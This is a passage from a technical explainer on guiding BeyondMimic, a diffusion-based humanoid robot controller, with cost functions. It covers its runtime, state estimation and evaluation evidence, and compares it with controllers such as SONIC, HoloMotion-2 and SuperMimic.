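B = −ln(δ) + ½ × [((x − 2δ) ÷ δ)² − 1], if x is smaller than δ

The two pieces meet with the same value and the same slope. With distances in metres and an illustrative threshold of 0.1:

| Gap | Ordinary logarithm | Relaxed barrier | Push away from the obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m | 0.69 | 0.69 | 2 |
| 0.1 m | 2.30 | 2.30 | 10 |
| 0.05 m | 3.00 | 2.93 | 15 |
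| Contact | Infinite | 3.80 | 20 |
| 5 cm inside | Undefined | 4.93 | 25 |

The barrier's push keeps growing inside the obstacle, so guidance can move a bad prediction back out. But a collision has a finite cost, which a strong enough competing goal can outweigh, so the barrier, unlike a hard constraint, doesn't rule out collisions.

A different formula can let the character use the same object. For a block on the floor, Huang and colleagues set every distance outside the block to zero, so that a predicted path through the block raised the cost but standing near it did not. They combined this with a waypoint on each of several platforms, and the character jumped from one to the next. They also treated other characters as moving obstacles by comparing predicted positions at the same future moment, which let 16 characters cross a field of pillars while avoiding one another.

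### Passing through fixed poses

For motion inpainting, the user specifies a few future poses, called keyframes, such as a crouch followed half a second later by a standing pose with one arm raised.

Diffuse-CLoC imposes a keyframe by giving it zero noise. Alternatively, the user can write a cost:

G = Σ ‖predicted pose − keyframe pose‖²

This sum includes only the moments that have keyframes. It can also cover just part of the body, such as the right hand. Huang and colleagues used it to make a character touch a ball.

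The later version of BeyondMimic appears to use a cost for key poses. Its November abstract lists motion inpainting among the tasks that classifier guidance makes possible, and 网易 includes key poses among the goals that guide denoising, along with velocities, waypoints and distances to obstacles. Neither gives the formula. The advantage of a cost is that if the robot can't reach the requested pose in time, guidance can produce one close to it, whereas a pose at zero noise stays in the prediction however unrealistic it is.

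Sparse keyframes cause problems with either method. *Guided Motion Diffusion for Controllable Human Motion Synthesis* (2023) describes two typical failures in animation. The model may remove the keyframe during denoising as if it were noise, or the character may jump into position for that one frame and out again. The paper's remedy, which Diffuse-CLoC adopted, is to give more weight to the numbers that describe the whole body's location. In Diffuse-CLoC, only nine of the 165 numbers in a state describe the root, so without the extra weight they could have little effect on the network's output.

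Fixing a pose in the prediction also doesn't guarantee that the body reaches it. Huang and colleagues joined training motions at random and took keyframes from them at one-second intervals. The character's joints missed the keyframe positions by 0.116 on average and its root by 0.322 (presumably in metres), even though the prediction contained the exact poses. These errors were smaller than those of a separate planner and tracker, but a root error of 32 cm would be too large for sitting on a chair.

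BeyondMimic predicts only 0.64 seconds ahead, so a keyframe two seconds away can't affect the movement until it is within that window. If the pose needs a run-up, the user has to specify poses along the way.

### Adding costs

To make the robot walk to a waypoint without hitting anything, the user adds together the waypoint and obstacle costs. Suppose the waypoint is 2 m straight ahead and a pillar stands to the right of the path, with its centre 0.8 m ahead and 0.6 m to the right. The pillar's centre is 1 m from the robot. If the pillar and the sphere around the robot's torso each have a radius of 0.2 m, the gap between them is 0.6 m.

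For the torso at a single predicted step, ignoring the slight braking at this distance, the gradients are:

| Source | Forward | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Waypoint | 3.93 | 0 |
| Pillar | −1.33 | 1.00 |
| Both | 2.59 | 1.00 |

The pillar's push has a strength of 1 ÷ 0.6 = 1.67 and points directly away from it, backward and to the left. The sum points forward and about 21 degrees to the left. The straight path would have cleared the pillar by 20 cm. Guidance makes the robot pass a little wider, and the model turns this shift into footsteps.

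Adding costs multiplies the corresponding preferences, because

exp(−(G₁ + G₂)) = exp(−G₁) × exp(−G₂)

A trajectory must therefore do reasonably well on every cost, since a very small factor makes the whole product small. With invented costs for three ways of dealing with a pillar on the direct path:

| Trajectory | Waypoint cost | Obstacle cost | Combined preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through the pillar | 1.0 | 4.0 | 0.007 |
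| Around it | 1.5 | 1.0 | 0.082 |
| Standing still | 4.0 | 0.5 | 0.011 |

The costs favor going around the pillar over walking into it by a factor of about twelve, and over standing still by a factor of about seven, even though going around doesn't have the lowest cost in either column. Each preference is then multiplied by the model's own probability for that motion. If a sharp sidestep is a hundred times less likely than continuing straight, based on the recordings, the collision becomes the more probable prediction unless the user increases the guidance strength.

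The relative weights of the costs also matter. A waypoint 10 m away pulls with a strength of 20, as hard as the barrier pushes one body part away at contact. The barrier has an advantage because it acts on many body parts, but weights tuned in a small room could still let the robot brush against obstacles in a larger one, where waypoints can be farther away.

Costs can also cancel out and leave the robot stuck. If a 3 m wide wall stands between the robot and a waypoint 2 m away, the waypoint pulls the robot forward with a strength of 3.93, and the wall pushes back equally hard when the gap is about 25 cm, so the robot stops there. To get around the wall from its middle, the robot would have to walk 1.5 m sideways, but it can move only about 0.6 m within the prediction horizon. Moving that far would raise the waypoint cost from 3.93 to 4.29 without reducing the obstacle cost. Staying put therefore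 has a lower total cost in each short prediction, even though a longer prediction would reveal the way around.

A single round pillar is a much weaker trap. In the same position but with a pillar of the size used above, if the robot moves slightly sideways, the pillar's cost pushes it further aside about three times as hard as the waypoint's cost pulls it back. The sway of normal walking should therefore be enough to send the robot around one side.

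Because the robot replans constantly, it could choose to pass a pillar on the left at one moment and on the right at the next. Huang and colleagues guarded against this by carrying the partly denoised states over to the next prediction instead of starting again from pure noise. In their tests, about 95% of characters crossed the field of pillars with or without this step. But without it, success at jumping over a box fell from 71% to about 40%, because changes of plan during the run-up made the character lose momentum.

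Getting around the wall requires a different solution, such as a waypoint at its edge. A person or a route planner can provide the waypoint, and the diffusion model then handles the walking. This division is sensible because finding a route across a room is a well-solved problem in robotics. However, BeyondMimic itself plans only a fraction of a second ahead. Frontier's entry on Liao and colleagues lists this short horizon among the limitations they acknowledge.

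### How hard to steer

Guidance can fail by being too weak or too strong, and the range that works depends on the task. Huang and colleagues call tuning its strength a key challenge. Jumping and crawling required a higher weight on clearing the obstacle, which sometimes made the movement unnatural. In BeyondMimic's August experiments, guidance made the version that represented the body by joint angles fall over.

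A new task can therefore still need tuning, even though it needs no retraining. A user who tries a cost function, watches the robot drift past the waypoint and doubles a weight is doing something similar to reward design. But each attempt is much faster, because a new weight takes effect at the next prediction, while a new reward requires another training run. Guidance is therefore an improvement even if a task needs twenty attempts.

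Tuning the strength cannot make up for missing data, though. In the one-number example, suppose the model has learned only walking, with speeds around 0.8 metres per second, and the user asks for 2. At a strength of 1, the prediction is 0.85, so the robot hardly responds. At a strength of 225, it is 1.88, more than five spreads above the average. The training data contains almost nothing this fast, so the network's commands there are close to guesswork. Any strength in between gives some mixture of weak response and unreliable commands. If the model has also learned to run, its training data includes a second cluster of recordings near the goal, and a moderate strength can be enough.

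Huang and colleagues saw the same problem when they asked a simulated character to reach overhead and it sometimes jumped on the spot. The training data contained jumps but no overhead reaching, so jumping was the model's most natural way to get a hand higher, and it was a reasonable solution under the cost. To prevent this, a user would need either recordings of people reaching up or an additional cost on the height of the feet, but the additional cost could rule out every movement similar to those in the training data.

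Such failures can be hard to predict because the cost function defines the user's goal without indicating whether the recordings contain a suitable movement. Someone who has only the trained model would have to try the task to find out, preferably in simulation.

Frontier's entry also reports that guidance works better for coarse objectives than for fine ones. The compromise between the score and the cost probably explains part of this. Suppose the closest natural movement leaves the hand 10 cm short of a target. If the score and the cost have equal weight, the hand settles 5 cm short, which is close enough to wave toward a shelf but not to press a button. Strengthening the guidance narrows the gap but moves the whole body further from familiar movement. The model's prediction errors add to the problem, since the real hand can end up 3 cm from the target even when the predicted hand reaches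 it exactly.

Coarse goals are also easier because many movements satisfy them. A robot can walk roughly north starting with either foot and at any point in its stride, so the model nearly always has a suitable continuation. To place its left foot on a particular tile, the robot must choose the right stride length several steps in advance, which is further ahead than BeyondMimic predicts. Steering therefore works much better for directing the body through a room than for precise work with the hands.

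### Training a controller to accept goals

A designer can avoid the gradient calculations by making goals an input during training. The main example is MaskedMimic, a 2024 controller for simulated humanoids. As NVIDIA's *Unified whole body control for physically simulated humanoids* explains, earlier controllers needed retraining whenever someone wanted to control the character in a different way. MaskedMimic addresses this by treating control as motion inpainting, which means filling in the missing parts of a motion.

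During training, the controller receives a description of the upcoming part of a recorded movement, with random parts of the description hidden. On one attempt it may receive only the target positions of the head and hands, and on another only a full pose one second ahead. It must produce actions that fit the visible parts. After training on enough combinations, it lets a user supply any part of the description and leave the rest blank. For example, someone wearing a virtual-reality headset can provide the positions of the head and hands, and the controller determines how the legs should move.

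For goals of this kind, MaskedMimic has clear advantages. It needs no gradient at run time and no guidance strength, and it was trained to meet such targets, whereas BeyondMimic is not given the cost function until the robot is already moving. However, MaskedMimic controls simulated characters, so these advantages may not carry over fully to a G1.

The weakness of MaskedMimic is that its designer must choose the types of input in advance, and the network cannot accept any other kind of goal. For example, MaskedMimic can follow a path around a pillar, but if training included no input for obstacles, another program has to produce the path. With BeyondMimic, the user adds the barrier cost and the model finds its own way around the pillar, at least when the detour is short.

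Classifier-free guidance, the usual way of making diffusion models follow written instructions, also requires the model to have trained on instructions of the type it will be given. This is because the method exaggerates the difference between the model's predictions with and without the instruction.

Reinforcement learning with a new reward takes longer to set up than either approach, but it can do things they can't. The policy practises the task itself, so it can learn to correct for the consequences of its actions. Its reward can depend on events many seconds later, which would let it learn to walk around the wall. The reward can also be a yes-or-no result, such as whether the cup is upright, because reinforcement learning doesn't need a gradient of the goal. The policy can also learn movements missing from the recordings, including reaching overhead, though these may look less human.

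If a robot will perform a task thousands of times, such as lifting the same crate onto the same shelf, the gain in precision and reliability justifies training a policy for it. Guidance makes more sense when the goal changes from minute to minute, or when a user wants to test an idea before training.

*NaP-Control* combines the two. It uses a trained diffusion policy as a prior, a source of smooth and natural actions, and learns new tasks by interacting directly with the simulator. This keeps much of what the model learned from the recordings and avoids repeated gradient calculations during control, but each new task requires more training.

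## Running the controller on the robot and testing new tasks

To walk the G1 to a door, the software has to turn sensor readings and a cost function into motor commands many times a second. In the August 2025 system, one control cycle goes roughly like this:

1. Sensors measure the joint angles and speeds and the rotation and acceleration of the body. External cameras locate the robot and the door.
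2. A state estimator combines these readings into the body's position, orientation and velocity.
3. The software adds the new state to the short history that the diffusion model receives.
4. The model generates a trajectory in 20 denoising steps, with the gradient of the cost steering each one toward the door.
5. The robot carries out the beginning of the trajectory, and the cycle starts again.

Liao and colleagues compute the cost function's gradient automatically with CppAD, a software library that records the function's arithmetic and applies the chain rule to it. This is quick because the cost is a short formula. Some other guided systems also trace the gradient back through the whole diffusion network, which takes much longer. BeyondMimic apparently avoids this, since it runs its network with TensorRT, which is designed to run trained networks, not differentiate them.

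### Twenty milliseconds

The tracking policies and the diffusion model differ greatly in how much computing they need:

| Process | Where it runs | Time |
|---|---|---|
| State estimation | On the robot | Updates every 2 ms |
| Tracking policy | The robot's own processor | Under 1 ms per command |
| Diffusion model | A separate computer with an RTX 4060 Mobile, a laptop graphics chip | About 20 ms per prediction |

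The diffusion model is slow because its network runs 20 times for each prediction, once per denoising step. Each run and its gradient calculation must finish in about 1 ms.

A tracking policy can run between two updates of the state estimator. Running the diffusion model in the same loop would block it for ten updates. BeyondMimic therefore runs the model asynchronously in a separate thread. The fast loop can keep reading the sensors and driving the joints while the model works from a snapshot of the robot's state. When a new prediction is ready, the robot switches to it.

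By then the snapshot is about 20 ms old. A robot walking at 1 metre per second has moved 2 cm, which hardly matters for reaching a door, but the delay matters more for balance. A body that has begun to topple behaves like an upside-down pendulum, and in a time t its lean grows by a factor of about

e^(t ÷ √(h ÷ g))

where h is the height of the centre of mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity. With the centre of mass 0.7 m above the floor, a plausible figure for the G1, the lean grows by 8% in 20 ms and by 45% in 100 ms. The random delays in the training of the tracking policies prepare the system for errors of the smaller kind.

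A much slower model would be difficult to use on a real humanoid because a falling robot, unlike a simulation, can't be paused while the network finishes its calculation. Wu and colleagues report that UniPhys, their controller for simulated characters, produces only 10 to 18 frames a second when it follows written instructions, which they list as a limitation.

Running the model on a separate computer also makes the robot depend on a connection that adds some delay and can fail. It is unclear whether the later version removed this dependence, because Frontier's entry gives neither its computing time nor the computer that ran it. With the change to latents, the decoder could run on the robot if it receives the robot's current state. It could then adjust the joint targets several times between predictions from the slower diffusion model, which would set the overall direction of the movement.

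### Working out where the robot is

The G1's joint and motion sensors don't directly measure how fast it is moving across the floor. BeyondMimic's state estimator calculates this speed mainly from the legs. It compares the motor torques with the movement they produced, and a mismatch indicates an outside force, such as the floor pushing on a foot. It then treats that foot as fixed in place. If the joint angles show that the foot moved 30 cm backward relative to the pelvis, the pelvis must have moved 30 cm forward. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining uncertain measurements, merges this result with the motion sensor readings.

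If the foot slips back 3 cm during the step, the pelvis moves forward only 27 cm, but the leg calculation still gives 30 cm. After ten such steps, the estimated position would be off by 30 cm unless another sensor corrected it. Getting up from the floor causes more trouble, because the robot may push off with its knees, forearms or back, while the calculation allows for contact only at the ends of the limbs. Liao and colleagues report that this drift occasionally caused failures, both when tracking policies were getting the robot up and when the diffusion model was recovering from a disturbance.

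For tracking policies, BeyondMimic can remove the inputs that depend on the state estimate, and it can also correct the robot's estimated position with a laser scanner. The scanner is used for LiDAR-inertial odometry, which matches successive scans of the room to measure how far the robot has moved. For the diffusion model, BeyondMimic used external motion-capture cameras, which improved the state estimate and supplied the positions of waypoints and obstacles.

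The diffusion model describes future movement relative to the robot's present position, so a steady 30 cm error in its estimated position in the room doesn't disturb its gait. The robot walks normally but stops 30 cm from the waypoint, or hits a pillar that it should have cleared by 20 cm. An error in estimated velocity or tilt does affect the gait, because the model generates the next movement from these values. If the estimate includes sideways motion that isn't happening, the model may generate a step to match. According to Frontier's entry, the researchers acknowledge that errors in the state estimate carry over into the generated movement.

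The waypoint and obstacle demonstrations therefore test control with most of the perception problem removed. In an ordinary building, the robot would have to find a chair with its own sensors, perhaps while a table hid half of it. The laser scanner is a reasonable starting point, and roboticists have well-established ways of building a distance map from scans. But the map would have gaps and be less accurate than positions from motion capture. The August obstacle cost doesn't account for uncertainty in an obstacle's position, so a user would have to enlarge the obstacles to leave a safety margin.

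Joystick control should be the easiest task to run without the motion-capture cameras because it needs no map. But it still needs a good velocity estimate, and Liao and colleagues say the motion-capture data helps the diffusion model in general, so their August joystick demonstration may have relied on it too.

### How well the new tasks worked

The two versions of BeyondMimic come with several demonstrations of new tasks but very few measurements:

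| Task | Version | Setting | Result | Trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick walking | August | Apparently simulation | 80% success | 50 |
| Joystick walking | August | Robot | Demonstrated | No count |
| Waypoints | August | Robot | Demonstrated | No count |
| Obstacle avoidance | Both | Robot | Demonstrated | No count |
| Following a commanded speed | Later | Simulation | Error of 12.14% walking, 13.65% running | No count |
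| Walking into running | Later | Robot | Demonstrated | No count |
| Motion inpainting | Later | Robot, according to the abstract | Demonstrated | No count |

In August 2025, Liao and colleagues wrote that existing methods could not guide a diffusion model with cost functions on a real humanoid. Even one successful walk around a pillar is valuable evidence here, because it shows that delays, sensor errors and the cost function's effect on the robot's motion did not together make it fall. But someone deciding whether to rely on the robot would also need to know how many walks ended in a collision or a fall, and how the obstacles were arranged.

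The 80% success rate for joystick control comes from the test of state descriptions, in which the robot had to follow four commands over 12 seconds. If that rate stayed the same, the robot would complete five such tests in a row, or a minute of commands, about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Some of the failures may not have been falls.

A G1 counted as fallen only if its head dropped below 20 cm, so one that ended up on its hands and knees would probably not have counted. This generous definition matters most for the push test, where the model scored 100%, because falling was the only way to fail it.

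If the percentage errors in speed in the later version are relative to the commanded speed, they amount to about 0.12 metres per second at a commanded speed of 1 metre per second, and about 0.41 metres per second for a run at 3 metres per second. Someone steering with a joystick would correct such an error almost without thinking, but a program that estimated the robot's position from its commands alone could be wrong by more than a metre after ten seconds of walking.

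Some error is unavoidable because a walking person's pelvis speeds up and slows down with every step, so a robot that moves naturally can't match a constant command at each instant. Guidance also produces a compromise between the commanded speed and the recorded speeds, which could make the robot consistently too slow or too fast. That consistent error would build up, whereas fluctuations within a stride cancel out. Frontier's entry does not separate the two kinds of error.

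BeyondMimic identifies the figures as simulation results, and the error on the robot could be larger. If slipping feet make the estimated speed 10% too high, the estimate can match the commanded speed while the robot moves about 9% too slowly.

Motion inpainting has the least evidence from tests on the real robot. Liao and colleagues report in their November abstract that it transferred to the robot along with the other new tasks. The summary in Frontier's entry repeats this, but the entry's more detailed account of the hardware tests mentions only obstacle avoidance and the change from walking to running. Neither source gives the distance between the requested poses and the ones the robot reached, which is the obvious measure of success.

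### Stumbles and short predictions

Frontier's entry reports stumbles at the start and end of motions. With the diffusion model, these may come partly from the history it receives. A robot that an operator has just set down has been standing still or hanging from a support, and the training data may contain few examples of walking off from such a start. A recording can also stop while the performer is still moving, in which case it contains no example of coming to rest.

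If this is right, merging skills into one model helps in practice because the robot can keep walking between tasks instead of stopping one controller and starting another. The difficulty would remain at the start and end of each session.

The 0.64-second horizon causes the problem with long walls described earlier, where every short prediction favours staying put. It also leaves less room for error as the robot moves faster. At speed v, the robot covers a distance of 0.64v within one prediction. To stop in that distance, it needs a deceleration of

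v² ÷ (2 × 0.64v) = v ÷ 1.28

This is about 0.8 m/s² at a walking speed of 1 m/s, which is gentle, and 2.3 m/s² at a running speed of 3 m/s, which requires several hard braking steps. The obstacle cost helps the robot react somewhat earlier because it takes effect before the predicted body reaches the obstacle, but the effect is weak at a distance.

The August obstacle demonstrations took place at walking pace because the model had learned only walking, so they don't show that a robot could avoid the same pillar at a run. A longer horizon would help with both walls and braking, but Diffuse-CLoC did worse when its predictions reached two seconds ahead, so extending the horizon would take more than a faster computer.

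### Going still

Liao and colleagues noticed that the diffusion model tends to keep the robot largely motionless in situations unlike those in its training data, such as when the robot has fallen or run into the gantry, the frame that holds it up between tests. An operator can then put the robot back on its feet, and it carries on. Policies from reinforcement learning often make a robot thrash about in such situations, which is dangerous for anyone nearby, so the researchers suggest that staying still could be very useful outside the laboratory.

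This observation comes from working with the robot, without a count of how often it went still or a matched test of another policy. Going still does help in both examples, because a robot lying on the floor cannot fall any further, and a frame can hold up a robot that has stopped against it.

Holding still is much less safe halfway through a stride. A walking robot stays up by placing its next foot in time, so if its legs stop moving, it falls on whatever is in front of it. Holding still would also be a poor response on a staircase, or when someone's hand is caught under the robot's arm, because motors that hold a position keep pressing.

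The model also might not go still in those cases. It generates movement that continues from the recent past, and in both reported examples the robot had probably already stopped or nearly stopped, so staying still was a likely continuation. If the robot tripped at full speed, the model might continue the rapid movement instead. If this explanation is correct, the model goes still only once the robot has come to rest, which offers no protection during a fall.

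This response could also disappear as the model learns more skills. Lying on the floor was outside what the August model had learned. A model that had also learned to get up would treat that position as the start of a movement, and the robot might begin to rise while an operator was leaning over it. An engineer who wanted a dependable safe response would have to build it separately, for example as a program that detects a fall and reduces the motor torques.

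### What "unseen" covers

In their November abstract, Liao and colleagues claim that BeyondMimic can solve "unseen downstream tasks", which they describe as "never encountered during training". A task can be new in several ways, some of them much harder to handle than others.

A new goal can be as simple as a point on the floor that no recording leads to but that the robot can reach with steps it has learned. A new sequence puts learned skills in an order that no performer used, such as a left turn followed by a spin kick. A new movement is unlike anything in the recordings, such as reaching overhead when the robot has learned only to walk. A new kind of contact involves exchanging forces with the world in an unfamiliar way, such as by pushing a door, sitting on a chair or lifting a crate.

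| Demonstration | New goal | New sequence | New movement | New kind of contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joystick walking | Yes | Probably | Not shown | No |
| Waypoints | Yes | Probably | Not shown | No |
| Obstacle avoidance | Yes | Probably | Not shown | No |
| Walking into running | Yes | Possibly | Not shown | No |
| Joystick walking into a kick or tumble | Yes | Probably | Possibly, in the transition | No |
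| Motion inpainting | Yes | Possibly | Possibly | No |

Every demonstration has a new goal. Most probably also involve a new sequence of motions, since a user moving a joystick freely will soon ask for a combination of turns and stops that no performer made. The transition from walking to running is less certain to be new, because a performer may well have sped up from a walk to a run during a recording. The switches into kicks and tumbles may have happened only in simulation.

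There is no good evidence of a new movement, even from inpainting, where one is most likely to appear.

None of the demonstrations involves a new kind of contact. The robot puts its hands on the floor in cartwheels, but the tracking policies were trained on this, and in obstacle avoidance the robot tries not to touch anything. The closest example is from Diffuse-CLoC, which researchers at the RAI Institute developed for simulated characters. Its characters touched a ball and jumped onto platforms.

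BeyondMimic's design makes this kind of task difficult. In the August version, a state describes only the robot's own body, so a cost function can't depend on the predicted position of a box or the angle of a door. The model also hasn't been trained to lean into something that gives way slowly. The nearest thing to a test came when a gantry blocked the robot's path. The robot stood still, so a similar response to a heavy door would leave the door closed.

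The researchers have a good argument for calling these tasks unseen. People ordinarily define a task by its goal, and someone who can walk can go to an unfamiliar shop without learning a new way of moving. By that standard, a goal that the user sets only after training is an unseen task. Earlier joystick controllers usually learned to follow commands through a reward for matching the commanded velocity. BeyondMimic was trained without such a reward, yet the same model could follow a joystick, walk to a waypoint or walk around a pillar. The number of possible goals is unlimited, so the training data can't have contained them all.

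An objection to calling these tasks "unseen" is that they are close to what the recordings already contain. In August, Liao and colleagues trained the diffusion model on varied walking motions, then tested it on three tasks that consist of walking in a chosen direction. Choosing among familiar steps is useful, but readers may well take "unseen tasks" to mean that the robot can work out how to do something like open a door.

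Joystick control was new to the model but familiar to the researchers, who used it to compare two ways of describing the robot's state, one of which failed every time. A task that helps show which design works is a weaker test of generality than one proposed after the design is finished. This objection applies less to waypoints and obstacles, which were not part of that comparison, but the researchers chose those tasks too and do not report any tasks that they tried without success.

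The two versions also use "zero-shot" differently, which adds to the confusion. The August abstract uses it for tasks the model was not trained for, while the November version uses it for skills that worked on the real robot without further training there. The November sense can apply even to a movement the robot has practised thousands of times in simulation.

According to 商傳媒, the G1 performed 30 representative motions. These needed no further training on the robot, but each had a tracking policy trained in simulation with rewards for reproducing that motion. They are evidence of good imitation and successful transfer to the robot, but not of the ability to perform unseen tasks. 商傳媒 confuses transfer with performing unseen tasks when it reports that the motions required no additional task-specific training.

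The claim accurately describes the training, but "unseen goals" would describe the results better. The demonstrations do not fully support the abstract's closing phrase, "generalization and versatility beyond training setups", if it includes new movements or new kinds of contact.

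## What this means for general-purpose humanoid control

Suppose someone asks a household robot for a bottle of water from the refrigerator. The robot has to understand the request, find the refrigerator, walk to it, pull the door open, grasp the bottle and carry it back. If the bottle slips, the robot has to notice and try again. The errand might take two minutes, and BeyondMimic covers only part of it:

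| Ability | In BeyondMimic |
|---|---|
| Moving the body | Yes, this is its main strength |
| Handling objects | No, the model's states describe only the robot |
| Perceiving the surroundings | No, motion-capture cameras located the obstacles and waypoints |
| Planning over minutes | No, the later version predicts 0.64 seconds ahead |
| Accepting instructions | Partly, through a joystick or a cost function |
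| Recovering from errors | Partly, the robot can regain its balance but doesn't check whether a task has failed |

These gaps are reasonable in research on whole-body movement, but they mean that BeyondMimic can be only one part of a general-purpose robot. The World Humanoid Robot Games of August 2026 showed a similar imbalance across humanoid robotics. Robots beat the human record time for 100 metres but struggled with fine handling. A sprint suits today's training methods because the track is flat, the robot touches nothing but the ground, and it can practise the same stride millions of times in simulation. Sprint speed also depends on motor power, so it is poor evidence for any particular control method.

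### One tracker for many more motions

BeyondMimic trains a separate tracking policy for each recording and merges the skills afterwards. *SONIC*, from NVIDIA (Luo, Yuan and colleagues, 2025), instead trains a single policy on 611 hours of motion, about 250 times the length of the LAFAN1 dataset. Training took seven days on 128 GPUs.

SONIC has three encoders: one for robot motion, one for human poses, and one for head and hand positions together with leg motion. Training pushes all three to produce the same short code, or token, for the same movement. A decoder combines the token with the last ten steps of sensor readings and outputs joint targets. The same policy can therefore be driven by a person in a virtual-reality headset, a video or a motion planner.

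The team tested SONIC in simulation on 7,016 clips of movement types absent from its training data. It completed 98.5% of them, compared with 82.0% for a BeyondMimic tracker the team had retrained to follow many motions at once. As Luo and colleagues acknowledge, the comparison mainly reflects differences in data, because the BeyondMimic tracker had learned only from LAFAN1. Completing four out of five unfamiliar clips is impressive for a tracker trained on two and a half hours of recordings. On a physical G1, SONIC completed 123 of 124 motions, with one attempt at each.

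SONIC adds a planner that lets a user direct the robot. The planner generates 0.8 to 2.4 seconds of movement from a commanded speed, direction and style, and can replan every 100 milliseconds. The robot walked stealthily, squatted, crawled and boxed on command, without retraining of the planner or the tracker. SONIC does the same job as BeyondMimic's joystick guidance, with a wider range of movements.

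A tracker that covers many movements can still fail at the hardest ones. *OmniXtreme*, by Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), focuses on flips, breakdancing and martial arts. Like BeyondMimic, it trains specialist policies and distils them into one model. A smaller network then learns to correct that model's commands. This network trains in a simulator with more realistic motors, which lose torque at high speed and can shut down if they brake too hard.

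On a physical G1, OmniXtreme succeeded in 143 of 157 attempts (91%) at 24 motions, including 53 of 55 attempts at flips. This is much better evidence that a learned policy can perform acrobatics dependably than BeyondMimic's hardware demonstrations, which lack such counts. But the motions came from OmniXtreme's training library. In simulation, it completed 89.5% of unfamiliar motions, only about four percentage points more than a single policy trained with BeyondMimic's method. OmniXtreme also needs a reference motion at every moment, so a user can't just give it a goal.

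*HoloMotion-2 Technical Report* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that, like BeyondMimic's, predicts states and actions together, but receives goals as inputs instead of using a cost function. These goals can specify the full body at every step, or only a few body parts at chosen moments.

HoloMotion-2 uses flow matching, a relative of diffusion that usually needs fewer steps. Training mixes random noise x₀ with a recorded trajectory x₁, and the network learns to predict the difference

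v = x₁ − x₀

from the mixture. To generate a movement, the software starts from noise and adds one fifth of the predicted v five times. If a number starts at 0.2 and its clean value is 1.0, then v is 0.8 and each step adds 0.16. The largest version takes 6.4 milliseconds on a small computer that fits on the robot, whereas BeyondMimic's August 2025 model took about 20 milliseconds on a laptop graphics chip.

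After this imitation stage, the team trained the model further with reinforcement learning, and its average success rate on unfamiliar motions across four categories rose from 49% to 77%. BeyondMimic's merged model learns only by imitation, so it might also benefit from reinforcement learning. The gain could be smaller, though, because it doesn't have to follow unfamiliar reference motions.

Training on more recordings helped surprisingly little. A smaller version of HoloMotion-2 scored roughly 73% to 74% with 300 or 600 hours of motion and 74.7% with all 2,971 hours. *HoloMotion-1.5* (2026), a related tracker trained on more than 10,000 hours, completed 90.4% of the same test motions, compared with 90.0% for the largest HoloMotion-2 and 89.4% for SONIC (these figures count every motion equally, and most of the motions are everyday ones). Movements on the ground remain difficult. HoloMotion-2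 completed more of them than the other trackers in its comparison, but still only 29%.

### Three hours against seven days

SONIC's training used about 21,500 GPU-hours, which few university groups could afford. *SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) reports passing SONIC's score after three hours of training on one GPU. Qiayuan Liao also led the work on BeyondMimic, and Koushil Sreenath was a senior author of both papers.

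Besides the policy, SuperMimic trains a world model, a network that predicts the robot's next state from its current state and action. Because this network is differentiable, SuperMimic can calculate how to change each command to increase the reward over the next 32 steps, instead of estimating this by trial and error. One world model can be used for all the motions because they involve the same body and the same floor.

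| | SONIC | SuperMimic |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 128 L40 GPUs | One H100 GPU |
| Time | 7 days for the full run | 3 hours to pass SONIC's score |
| Training motion | 611 hours | 265 hours |
| Failures on 129,514 motions | 179 | 25 |

SuperMimic used about 1/7,200 as many GPU-hours as SONIC. Some of that difference comes from the hardware and the data. An H100 can be up to 5.5 times as fast as an L40, and SONIC trained on 2.3 times as much motion. Dividing by both numbers still leaves a factor of more than 500. SONIC also had to learn three kinds of input, and its seven days cover the whole training run rather than just the time it took to reach the score that SuperMimic passed.

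The failure counts are a weaker basis for calling SuperMimic the better tracker. As Liao, Shao and colleagues state in an appendix, both systems had trained on the test motions. The test therefore can't show which system copes better with unfamiliar movement. The test set was SuperMimic's entire training set but less than half of SONIC's. Failure meant breaking SuperMimic's own limits on height and tilt, whereas SONIC's usual definition has no tilt limit. Both systems completed more than 99.8% of the motions, though SONIC failed all 44 flips and all 22 side rolls, which is a real weakness.

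A controlled experiment gives better evidence of the method's speed. The team used SuperMimic and ordinary reinforcement learning to train on LAFAN1 with the same rewards and motions. SuperMimic scored 0.82 out of 1 after 1.2 hours on one GPU. Ordinary reinforcement learning scored 0.72 after 18 hours on eight GPUs, or 120 times as many GPU-hours.

Other groups have since built on this result. In *∇Mimic*, one group ran SuperMimic's official code three times and found that it completed 97.5% of the LAFAN1 clips on average. In *BlinkMimic*, Chen (2026) trained one policy for all forty clips in 3.4 minutes on a single consumer graphics card. *XMimic and XSoma* (2026) describes a method that was 1.3 times faster than Chen's when both ran on the same type of GPU.

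These training times weaken one reason for BeyondMimic's design. Training specialist policies and then merging them made sense when it was hard to train one policy on many recordings. A group that only wants to track the LAFAN1 motions can now train a single policy in minutes.

### Seeing the terrain

A robot that plans its own movement also has to see where it is going. In *Learning Whole-Body Humanoid Locomotion via Motion Generation and Motion Tracking*, Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a G1 this ability with an onboard laser scanner and onboard computers. A diffusion model takes a map of the ground's height and a target direction and generates half a second of movement, which a separate policy then tracks.

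The team expanded about five minutes of recorded motion into about an hour of training data by varying the obstacle heights and adjusting the movements to match. They first trained the generator and tracker separately on this data. They then trained the tracker with the generator's output on a wider range of terrain, so that it could learn to correct unsafe plans. This addresses the gap between planning and control, which BeyondMimic avoids by predicting states and actions together.

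The physical robot climbed onto a box 75 cm high, more than half its own height, and crossed hurdles and stairs. It could also climb over the corner of a box, a motion that was not in the recordings. However, the tracker had trained on boxes and hurdles, so a different kind of obstacle might require more training. BeyondMimic has not demonstrated anything comparable on uneven ground.

Zhang and colleagues argue that joint models like BeyondMimic's may still produce motion artifacts that make walking unstable. The concern is plausible, but their robot's success doesn't establish it, because the two systems differ in data, sensors and training. *Generate, Track, Improve* (2026) also combines a generator with a tracker. It uses depth cameras and fine-tunes the generator instead of the tracker.

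### Handling objects

Tasks such as picking up a bottle require the robot to coordinate its whole body with an external object. *DreamControl* (Kalaria, Harithas et al., 2025) uses a diffusion model during training to prepare for such tasks. The designer describes the movement in words and specifies where the wrist should be at a given moment. An existing model of human motion then generates a movement lasting almost ten seconds, which the team retargets to the G1.

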